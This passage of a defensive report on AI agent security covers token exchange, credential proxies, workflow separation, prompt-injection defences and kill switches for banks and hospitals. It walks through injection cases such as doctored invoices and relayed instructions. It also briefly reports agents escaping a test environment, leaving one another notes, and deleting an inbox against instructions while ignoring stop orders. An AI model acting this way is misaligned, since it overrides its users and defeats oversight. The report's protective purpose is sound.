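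When the request enters the domain, the entry point exchanges the access token for a transaction token at the domain's only token service. The transaction token records the request's purpose, the person behind it, the program that asked for the token and a transaction number. It can also include details that must not change until the work is finished. Each program in the chain checks the token's signature, domain and expiry time, then passes it on unchanged.

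In the draft's example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares, and the token fixes the action (buy), the stock and the quantity. A compromised program in the middle of the chain could ask the next program for 10,000 shares, but the next program would see 100 in the signed token.

A program can ask the token service for a replacement token. The replacement may permit less than the original but never more, and it must keep the same person, transaction number and trust domain. The service must refuse the request if the original has expired. It must also reject a token if it can't tell what the token permits, instead of treating it as unlimited. An agent that hands work to another agent can therefore pass on all or part of the authority it received.

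The fixed details are only as reliable as their source. If the invoice agent copies the account number from a doctored invoice when the transaction begins, the token will protect the fraudulent number from alteration until it reaches the payment system. The accounts department can avoid this by having its token service take account numbers from the supplier database and ignore the ones the agent submits.

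Some transactions start without a person's token, such as when an agent processes a mailbox every night. The draft then lets the requesting program write its own statement of whom it is acting for. Because there is no earlier grant to narrow, the token service's rules must limit what that program may request.

### Which standards are final?

A bank or hospital can already buy products that support much of this sequence, but some of the standards may still change.

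| Standard | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identifies a running program | Published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body |
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegates limited access to a program | Final since October 2012 |
| Token Exchange | Replaces one token with another, and can name both person and agent | Final since January 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail | Final since May 2023 |
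| DPoP | Ties a token to its holder's private key | Final since September 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries fixed details and limits through a chain of programs | Draft 11, July 2026 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Carries identity and authority from one trust domain to another | Draft 17, July 2026 |

All of these except SPIFFE come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Its OAuth working group has agreed on Transaction Tokens and planned to submit them for approval in December 2026.

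The final standards are enough for one agent acting for one person inside one organisation. The drafts matter more when several agents pass work to one another, but even the Transaction Tokens draft has no field specifically for an AI agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the actor field from Token Exchange. This is an individual's proposal, and the May version expired on 23 November 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are still maturing, and that people expect more detailed control from them than organisations have put in place.

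Agents may adopt the OAuth standards fairly easily, because the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already uses OAuth for authorisation. But OAuth support is weak evidence that access is narrow, because a tool can use OAuth and still accept a token with the scope "full access".

### Protecting the token from theft

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Issuing tokens just in time, binding them and using the credential proxy make them harder to steal, or harder to use once stolen.

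A just-in-time credential exists only while a task needs it, so an attacker who copies the agent's files after the task ends won't find a working credential. NIST observes that organisations commonly run short-lived agents but don't always realise that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

The Transaction Tokens draft expects tokens to last minutes or less, and its example token lasts six minutes. The thieves who robbed Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes. Expiry therefore helps most against someone who finds a token later, and much less against an intruder watching the agent work. It also fails if the agent keeps a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new tokens, which Thakker calls a long-lived secret by another name.

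Binding a token to its holder protects it during those minutes. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, does this with a pair of linked keys. The agent's software keeps the private key and sends the public key to the authorisation server when it asks for a token. The server puts the public key's fingerprint in the token. With each request to the records system, the software sends the token and a new message signed with the private key. The message contains the system's address, the time and a number used only once. The records system checks that the key behind the signature matches the fingerprint.

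A thief who copies the token from a log can't sign the message that must accompany it under DPoP. An old message is of little use, because it applies to one address and soon expires. NIST expects DPoP to help against many kinds of token theft, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the agent's machine and can sign messages there. Keeping the private key in a security chip would stop the intruder from copying it, but not from using it on that machine.

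A credential proxy keeps the key out of the agent, so a hijacked agent has no key to reveal. Thakker told Help Net Security that a proxy is the only way to do this for services that accept only fixed API keys. In the strongest arrangement he describes, the proxy verifies which agent is making the request, then obtains a short-lived credential for that one call and attaches it.

A badly designed proxy can make security worse. A proxy that adds a credential to any request it receives is a confused deputy, because a hijacked agent can use the credential without seeing it. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the logs. And if secrets are stored on the same machine as the agent, an intruder who takes over the machine may get both the agent and the secrets. Thakker concludes that the proxy needs a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list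 of permitted destinations.

These controls don't stop a hijacked agent that is still running. Suppose the invoice agent reads a hidden instruction at 14:00, then requests a new token when its current one expires at 14:05. SPIRE finds the same program on the same server, and the authorisation server receives a normal request from a registered agent. DPoP's check succeeds because the agent's software has the right private key, and a proxy would again attach a valid credential.

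Requiring a new request from a person for each new token would help the hospital, where the doctor asks for one summary at a time. The invoice agent works through a queue without a person making requests, so it can renew its token for as long as there are invoices. The Transaction Tokens draft allows a replacement token to outlast the original, but recommends limiting the number of replacements when it does. Without such a limit, someone has to notice the hijacking and tell the token service to refuse further renewals.

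### Tracing, intent and concentrated risk

Very short-lived identities can make an investigation harder. If an agent gets a new name for every task, the logs may fill with thousands of names that no longer refer to anything. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should last only as long as its task. A sensible compromise is to keep the identity and change only the credentials, so that the record-summary agent can have the same name for years while its tokens expire within minutes.

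Transaction numbers also let an investigator follow one request from start to finish, if the token service and every program log them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid programs from logging complete tokens, which someone could steal and reuse, but allow them to log a hash, a fingerprint that identifies a token without revealing it. Their draft also requires a replacement token to preserve the list of programs that asked for it but doesn't specify how, so two vendors could both comply and still produce incompatible records.

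Several readers who commented on NIST's August post raised a more fundamental objection. One argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that an agent can depart from what the person originally approved, by switching tools or delegating the task halfway through, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

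The objection is right about the hospital's agent. Its token keeps it out of other patients' records but doesn't ensure that its summary is accurate, and a summary that omits an allergy is dangerous. Detailed permissions give more protection when the action itself causes the harm, as with a payment. If a token allows only one payment of €123.50 to one merchant's account, a hijacked agent can misuse very little, provided the details were correct when the authorisation server issued the token.

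Narrow permissions are also hard to define in advance because an agent chooses its own steps. The concept paper asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict those steps. 1Password, which sells password-management software, wants authorisation that adapts in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. That requires a way to judge the behaviour, and if the judge is another model reading the same documents, the same hidden text might mislead it.

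NIST's later design tenets instead separate what an agent may do from what it tries to do, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. If fixed rules outside the model determine all access, text that manipulates the model can't extend its permissions. This addresses the part of the objection about an agent gaining access, but not the part about it misusing the access it already has.

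Token services and proxies also concentrate risk. Whoever has a token service's signing key can forge its tokens, as the intruders at Hugging Face did. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with. He advises companies not to leave copies of signing keys in unsecured storage, and to destroy old keys after replacing them. An attacker might also set up a fake token service to collect the access tokens that programs send to it, so the Transaction Tokens draft requires programs to verify the service before they send anything.

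Keeping keys in one proxy is probably still an improvement for most organisations. Without a proxy, twenty agents might keep twenty copies of a key on machines that open files from strangers all day. The proxy doesn't open invoices or referral letters, and a security team can watch one machine more closely than twenty. However, a successful attack on the proxy, or an ordinary outage, affects every agent.

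### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Besides identification and least privilege, the center asked how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to keep tamper-proof logs, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

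The project began with agents that organisations run themselves. It left outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so it did not initially cover customers' agents at banks. The suggested test cases were office work, security analysis and software development. None was specific to finance or healthcare, although an agent that needs several data sources for everyday office tasks has much in common with the invoice agent.

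The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session planned for 10 November. The August post, which drew on these responses, still referred to NIST's advice on managing tokens as a draft, but on 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

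NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten tenets. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are high, although NIST warned in an August post that too many approval requests lead people to click "allow" without thinking. The system should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

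The tenets apply to consumers' agents as well as those of organisations. NIST intends the tenets to work together. For example, preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments. Its project page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The page lists the project as still soliciting comments, which the centre now reviews on a rolling basis. NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in its laboratories and then publish a practice guide with complete example systems and instructions for building them.

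## How can work be divided so that agents cannot misuse one another?

Narrow tokens can't fully protect the invoice agent, because it both reads documents from strangers and pays out money. To separate these tasks, the accounts department has to divide the work among several programs and give each only part of the access. How much this helps depends on where the department divides the work and what the programs can still send one another.

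### Counting what a compromised agent can reach

Suppose one agent runs the whole invoice process. It can read and send email from the accounts mailbox, edit supplier records (which hold bank details and open orders), and instruct the payment service. Red Hat (2026) calls an agent with such broad access a single point of compromise.

A graph makes the blast radius easier to count. Each agent, system or group of people is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can make the second act. For a database, returning data counts as acting. The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach by following the arrows from the compromised node.

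Arrows lead from the invoice agent to the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment service. Another leads from the mailbox to the staff and suppliers who receive its messages, because people act on emails from the accounts department. The last leads from the payment service to the company's bank account. A hijacked invoice agent can therefore reach all five other nodes in the process.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and permissions in agent systems, describes a method that counts all the resources an identity can access in a graph of permissions. If the graph shows only direct permissions, the count misses anything an agent can do by asking another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a graph that also includes messages between agents. In its example, a user asks an agent that handles text messages to read a new one. The message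 contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, and the messaging agent passes it on.

*AgentLens* (2026) searches for paths from outside entry points to critical operations and examines the weaknesses along each path and the safeguards an attacker would have to satisfy or bypass. These details matter for the invoice process because a connection that can carry any message is far more dangerous than one that can carry only an invoice number.

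### Deciding where to divide the workflow

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a hidden instruction to collect the data and send it to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but that they can't protect customers who combine tools from different sources themselves.

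The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't quite fit an agent that might pay the wrong account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

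The invoice agent has all three properties. The department could accept invoices only from trusted senders, but an attacker may have taken over a trusted supplier's email account. The department could also keep the agent away from real records and payments, which would suit a trial but not a working accounts department. The most practical choice is to let the agent read invoices but have a person or a separate program make the payments. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

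Meta also allows an agent's access to change during a session. For example, an agent might research a supplier online without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the supplier records. A hidden instruction from a web page might still influence the agent, but it could no longer send the records out.

An agent that passes the test may still be unsafe. Meta notes that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also applies to only one agent session at a time. So if a designer treats messages from the company's own agents as trustworthy input, an agent that reads invoices and another that pays them could both pass, even though together they have all three properties.

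### Separating duties

Separation of duties, a rule accountants used long before computers, means that nobody can both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, notes that NIST's catalogue of security controls includes the rule, and cites Microsoft guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. Automation can unintentionally undo this separation. Gartner analyst Greg Harris points out in Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware* that agents now perform tasks such as processing accounts payable, which used to require several people's approval.

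The department now replaces its single agent with three programs:

- The reader is an AI agent that opens invoices in the mailbox and extracts their details. It can't send email, see the supplier records or make payments.
- The matcher is an AI agent that compares those details with the supplier records, which it can read but not change. If they agree, it requests a payment.
- The payment service is a conventional program with no language model. It carries out the matcher's requests.

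If these programs can send one another any text, dividing the work does not reduce the number of nodes a hijacked reader can reach. There are still five: the mailbox, the matcher, the supplier records, the payment service and the bank account. The reader can no longer reach the people who receive the mailbox's messages, but it can now reach the matcher. It could send the matcher a message saying that a manager has approved an urgent payment to a new account, and the matcher could pass on the request.

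According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. In Jing's design, the agent drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules approves or refuses it, a separate program carries out approved actions, and an auditor program reviews the log. Each approval works only once and only for the exact file the gate checked, so an agent can't get a harmless action approved and then substitute another. In tests the design stopped most attacks, though a sandbox accounted for a substantial part of the improvement.

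The payment service could use the same method, so that nobody could reuse an approval to pay an order twice.

### Should agents call one another?

Jake Lundberg, the HashiCorp executive who recommends ring-fencing, would stop agents from contacting one another at all. *AI Agents Demand Workflow Isolation and JIT Credentials*, a machine-written summary of his podcast appearance, quotes him as saying that anyone who lets agents talk to other agents has "already lost this game".

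His argument starts from the fact that agents may try unexpected ways to finish a task. An agent that lacks permission for a step can ask another agent that has it, and that agent can ask a third. The chain then has far more privilege than any single agent in it, and each agent may become a confused deputy.

Lundberg would instead copy the way companies divide work among people. Each agent has one speciality and takes its jobs from a work queue, a list where one program leaves a task and another collects it. A central layer coordinates the queues, and the agents can neither see nor call one another. The reading agent could not find the payment service or request money from it. The queues also keep a record of each hand-off, which helps regulated companies with their audits. The product he suggests appears in the summary as "CFKA", probably a mishearing of Kafka, a widely used system for passing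 messages between programs.

Others would let agents cooperate directly but check every call. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, supports the A2A protocol, in which an agent publishes a card that lists its capabilities and how callers must prove their identity. AWS also advises customers to divide their networks into public, internal and privileged zones and open only the connections they need. A network boundary doesn't identify the caller, so AWS recommends combining it with permission checks in the software. Valenzuela says in *The Agent Identity Problem* that agents should treat every call as a request from an unknown user, even if they have worked with the caller before. But he warns that a hijacked agent can still pass identity checks.

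Direct calls make cooperation more flexible. If a total is hard to read, the matcher could ask the reader to look again, whereas a process built on queues needs a return queue and a rule for using it. Shared protocols are also useful between companies, which are unlikely to share a coordination layer. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) studies Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a shopping agent works with a merchant's agent, a payment processor's agent and an agent that manages the customer's payment credentials.

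Queues suit the invoice process better than direct calls because its steps hardly vary and the reader never needs to choose which agent to contact. Direct calls suit less predictable work, but each new connection adds an arrow to the graph and a permission that the organisation must set up and maintain.

### A poisoned message on a permitted path

A queue stops the reader from contacting programs outside the plan, but the reader still has to send its results to the matcher. If those results include free text, a hidden instruction can travel with them, much as the harmful rules did in *Agents of Chaos*.

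Signing the messages gives some protection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) proposes a design in which each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents and task that produced it. In a system of six agents, signing reduced successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature reveals a forged or altered message, but a hijacked reader can put a valid signature on its own false report.

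*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes the broader principle that information must not become more trusted just because it passes from one agent to another. Text from an invoice should still count as outside data when the matcher receives it, whether through a queue or a direct call. The paper's method protects systems in which a parent agent calls other agents as tools, so it is clear whose instructions count. This protection may be harder to apply with a shared queue, because there may be no single agent in charge and no obvious place to keep outside data separate from instructions.

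If the reader and the matcher keep their notes in shared memory, a hidden instruction could also reach the matcher without entering the queue. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain.

### Restricting hand-offs to fixed fields

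The department can close this path by leaving no room for instructions in the message. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an agent that reads untrusted material can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. The agent that acts on them never sees the original text. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

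One design by Jacob and colleagues is for a shopping agent. The reading agent scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The buying agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. A hidden instruction to choose another product can distort the scores of the review that contains it, but the instruction can't reach the buying agent.

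For the invoice process, the reader could fill in a form with these fields:

- a supplier number from the list of registered suppliers
- an order number
- an amount
- one of the currencies the company uses
- a yes-or-no answer to whether the invoice gives new bank details.

Software outside the model would reject any form with other content. The form has no field for an account number, because the payment service takes the number from the supplier records. If the invoice gives new bank details, the case goes to a member of staff.

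Sometimes the system has to pass on text, such as a supplier's explanation of a discount. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a pattern, proposed by Willison, that keeps such text away from the agent that acts. The system stores the text under a label, and the matcher handles only the label. Conventional software replaces the label with the text when it shows the case to a clerk. This follows the paper's general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

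*Twin Agent* (2026) is less strict. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to another, which acts on them. Designers can trade security against usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain, but the method offers no formal guarantee. A payment process has little need for such hints, because the matcher mostly needs a few numbers.

The fixed form finally reduces the reader's blast radius:

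| Design | Compromised program | Nodes it can reach | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Invoice agent | Mailbox, people who receive its messages, supplier records, payment service, bank account | 5 |
| Three programs, free text | Reader | Mailbox, matcher, supplier records, payment service, bank account | 5 |
| Three programs, fixed form | Reader | Mailbox, matcher | 2 |
| Three programs, fixed form | Matcher | Supplier records, payment service, bank account | 3 |

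The reader's count of two includes the matcher because the reader can still make it check a false invoice. The count leaves out one narrow path, in which the false details agree with an open order and the matcher requests a payment. That payment can go only to the registered account of the order's supplier and can't exceed the value of the order.

The matcher has more access than the reader, but it never receives text from outside. An attacker would need another way to compromise it, such as a stolen credential or a malicious software package. The payment service should therefore check each request against the open orders itself rather than rely on the matcher.

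### False values in valid fields

Software can check that a field contains the right kind of value, but the value can still be false. If the form had a field for an account number, the attacker's number would pass because it has the same format as the supplier's. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar attack that changes the amount of a payment. A user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "correction" among the transactions changes the total, so the agent uses the right tool and pays the right person but sends the wrong amount. Signing the payment would not prevent this. According to *Whispers of Wealth*, the signed mandates in Google's protocol protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it.

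The accounts department therefore has to compare each important value with a source that the invoice can't influence. It can check the amount against the order, and the goods against the warehouse's delivery record. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, suggests requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. To confirm an account number, the clerk should call the supplier on a phone number already on file, because an attacker who changes the account number in an invoice can change the phone number too.

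People can't check every invoice this carefully, as *A2AS* points out, so the department should ask for confirmation only when bank details change. Some fraud will still succeed. For example, if someone has already altered the supplier records, the payment service will use the wrong account and every check will pass.

### Closing off the machines

Queues and forms control only what the programs send through them, so an attacker who takes over the reader's machine may be able to bypass them. The reader is especially exposed because it opens files from strangers, and a malicious attachment could exploit a flaw in the software that opens it.

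A sandbox limits what such an attachment can damage. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each agent and each of its tool servers in a separate container, a sandbox with its own files and processes. The platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, which is usually a tool's and never the agent's. An attacker who takes over one tool can't see the files of the agent or the other tools.

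By default, the platform shuts down an agent after five idle minutes but keeps its files and conversation for the next session, so a hidden instruction saved among them could take effect again. The accounts department could avoid this by opening each invoice in a new container and keeping only the completed form. Sandboxes can also fail, and an intruder may then take over the whole server, as happened at Hugging Face.

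An egress allowlist makes it harder to send out stolen data. The reader's machine needs to contact only the mailbox, the language model and the queue, so the department can block every other address. Willison points out that an agent can also pass on stolen data by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. For agents that must browse the web, Meta suggests allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources, because an agent could write stolen data into an address it put together itself.

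An allowlist also leaves the permitted addresses open to misuse, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in a software store.

The department also needs separate test and production environments. Test agents process invented invoices and the test payment service moves no money, so staff can safely find out what a hostile invoice would do. The test environment should have its own credentials, queues and supplier records, and no network connection to production. If a developer copies a production key into the test environment, a compromised test agent may be able to make real payments. Services shared between the two environments create a similar risk. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped their test environment through an internal service.

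A change that works in testing can still cause harm if someone alters it on the way to production. In Benkovich and Valkov's approach, teams define an agent's instructions, tools, secrets and resource limits in files. Colleagues can review each change before it takes effect, and the team can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong.

### What the separation costs

The original invoice agent could handle an invoice that combined two orders and deducted a credit note, with the total explained in a covering letter. The new form has no fields for this, so the invoice has to go to a clerk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately stop agents from performing arbitrary tasks, accepting this loss of flexibility in exchange for security.

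The loss depends on how much the task relies on free text. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, fixed fields did not reduce the success rate of the shopping agent or a calendar agent. But a software bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because bug reports often explain the problem in ordinary language. The loss is probably smaller for routine invoices, since most of the useful information is in a few numbers.

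The department also has more to maintain. It now has three programs, two queues, a form and a set of rules, and a change to one may require changes to the others. Choosing the fields can be difficult too, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a workable set for the bug-fixing agent.

The added controls can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Jing's separation-of-duties design refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Its log silently lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Jing found four flaws, all by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. A bank that relies on such a log to show who approved a payment would need to test it under a full workload.

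The most serious drawback is that every agent depends on the orchestrator. In Benkovich and Valkov's platform, the orchestrator obtains each agent's secrets, requests the agent's network identity and has its container started. If the orchestrator stops working, all the agents stop too. Arrows in the graph lead from the orchestrator to every agent, so an intruder who controls it can reach the whole process.

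An orchestrator is safer without a language model, because hidden text can't change what it does. Microsoft recommends one that follows fixed logic and can't run commands on the machine, with all dangerous work confined to a sandbox. The order of steps in a workflow is a business decision, so it doesn't need to be worked out by a model each time. An intruder could still exploit a software flaw in the orchestrator or steal an administrator's credentials. The accounts department can limit the damage by letting the orchestrator deliver payment requests but not approve them. The payment service would then refuse any request that doesn't match an open order, even if it came from the orchestrator.

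## How is a compromised agent noticed, cut off and replaced?

Dividing the work limits what a hijacked agent can do but doesn't stop it. The organisation still has to notice the compromise, stop new work, revoke the agent's credentials, find anything it started elsewhere, preserve the evidence and continue the service without it. Staff can't improvise ways to do this during an attack.

| Step | What must exist beforehand |
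|---|---|
| Detect the compromise | A picture of the agent's normal behaviour, and limits that trigger an alarm |
| Stop new work | A kill switch, and a named person with authority to use it |
| Revoke credentials | A separate identity for the agent, and systems that learn of a revocation quickly |
| Find what the agent started | A register of its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials |
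| Preserve the record | Logs that the agent can't change |
| Continue the service | Staff or a simpler program to take over, and clean backups |

### How much damage can an agent do before it stops?

A simple formula gives an upper limit:

Maximum damage = actions per minute × harm per action × (minutes until detection + minutes until access really ends)

Suppose an accounts department still uses a single agent to read invoices and pay them. An attacker hijacks the agent and uses it to make ten $2,000 payments a minute. The department takes 30 minutes to notice. It revokes the agent's credentials immediately, but the agent's current token works for another 15 minutes. The loss over those 45 minutes could reach 10 × $2,000 × 45 = $900,000.

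If revocation took effect immediately, the limit would fall to $600,000. Noticing the attack after 10 minutes instead of 30 would lower it to $500,000, even if revocation still took 15 minutes.

A cap on the number of payments limits the loss even if no one notices the attack. If the agent can make only 20 payments per run (one continuous piece of work), it can lose at most $40,000 in that run. But it reaches the cap in two minutes, and if it can then start a new run, it can keep paying at the same rate and the loss could still reach $900,000. The payment service should therefore count the payments itself, and only a person or a separate scheduling program should be able to start a run. A daily cap across all runs also limits the loss from repeated runs.

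A time cap has a similar effect. Limiting a run to five minutes would allow at most 50 payments, or $100,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. Both kinds of cap also stop an uncompromised agent on a busy day, so the department has to set them a little above its normal workload and decide who may raise them.

The formula applies only to an agent working alone. If the agent starts four copies of itself that each pay at the same rate, the limit rises to $4.5 million. Harm to patients is harder to measure in dollars, but a hospital can count records instead. An agent that reads 100 records a minute could expose 4,500 in the same 45 minutes.

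### Noticing the compromise

At Hugging Face, several tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them in time, so adding more alerts may not solve the problem. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and checking its reports against logs from independent monitoring systems. If the invoice agent reports 12 payments and the payment service has recorded 40, one of the two figures is wrong. The agencies also suggest automatic rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such a rule could remove most of the 30-minute delay, but a false alarm would hold up genuine payments.

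According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA says its Sentry system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Sentry runs separately from the machine it monitors, so an intruder who takes over the machine doesn't automatically control the monitor. But a hijacked invoice agent may never try to leave its boundary, because it can do damage with the tools and accounts it is supposed to use.

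Detecting this kind of misuse requires context. *Beyond Zero* (2026) gives the example of SalesGenie, an agent that is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. The agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid identities and pass the basic access check. A second check compares the employee's job, which covers only financial-services accounts in one region, with the document's contents, which concern company-level strategy. If the system also finds signs that someone is sending data out, it can withdraw some or all access. The security team may then interview the employee and a manager before restoring access.

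An agent that uses a person's login is especially hard to spot. Still, National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week. Some agents can evidently be detected, but the figure doesn't include any that get through.

Speed and timing are likely clues that an agent is using an employee's account. An employee who normally opens 30 records a day is unlikely to open 3,000 at a steady pace overnight, or to connect from a data centre while also signed in at her desk. These signs justify a check but don't prove anything, and an agent can slow down to avoid notice. The system could ask the employee to confirm with a fingerprint or a physical security key, which an agent with only her password can't provide. An agent on her own computer might use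 a session she has already opened, so the system should ask again before a sensitive action.

Giving each approved agent its own identity makes detection easier, because any automated activity under a person's login then breaks the rules, whatever its purpose.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop a fraudulent payment before it is sent. A clerk may know that a supplier has not changed banks, or that nobody ordered the goods on the invoice. The agencies recommend requiring approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

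In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how much agent overreach people catch. 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, including reading bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked about 40%. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, and they approved two out of three of the overreaching actions it asked about.

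These figures don't mean that clerks would approve 40% of fraudulent payments. No real money was at stake, and participants may have been happy with some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the average session took only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get tired. A clerk who approves hundreds of invoices a week might do worse.

Frequent prompts cause what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" out of habit. NIST compares this to an attack in which a criminal sends sign-in approval requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Once clicking is a habit, an approval no longer shows that anyone considered the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

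*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports concerning agents and users' files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts did not make a command's effect clear. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire with each request and finds that sending them more actions can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, so a bank can't use it to determine how many requests are too many.

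People get fewer approval prompts if they approve a set of actions together, as in the "flight plans" NIST points to. Seeing the actions together also helps people judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how a single action may not show the information a person needs to judge it. Changing a supplier's phone number looks harmless, unless the next step is to call that number to confirm a new bank account. But someone who approves a plan in the morning hasn't seen the invoices the agent will read in the afternoon, so software outside the model has to stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

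The department could instead require approval only for high-value payments, but with a threshold of $5,000, every $2,000 payment in the example would go through. A second threshold of $20,000 on the running total would stop the agent after ten payments, which take one minute.

Besides changes of bank details, the department should probably send large amounts and unusual totals to a clerk. The prompt should give the payee and the amount in plain language. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action can be undone. The clerk would then know when to take more care.

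### Pulling the kill switch

A kill switch has to work from outside the agent, because a model processes a message telling it to stop as more text and may not obey it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to.

In the invoice process, a kill switch would stop the orchestrator from assigning work to the agent, block the agent's network connections and freeze its queues. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) includes freezing queues among the first steps of a response. If the queues weren't frozen, the payment service could keep processing requests the agent had already sent.

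It is hard to establish how many banks can do this. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. It asked: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting for AI failures | 37.83% |
| Model kill-switch protocols | 34.35% |
| Adversarial attack preparedness | 15.65% |
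| Customer remediation | 12.17% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they show which area each respondent considered weakest, not how many banks lack a kill switch. A bank with a good kill switch could still rank it last of the four, and a bank with none might consider its regulatory reporting even worse. The respondents were also individuals, and several may have worked for the same bank.

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates the result by adding the top two answers together and treating them as missing controls. Wolters Kluwer (2026) encouraged this reading in its press release, which described the 34.35% as respondents whose kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights reported more accurately that respondents felt least prepared in these two areas.

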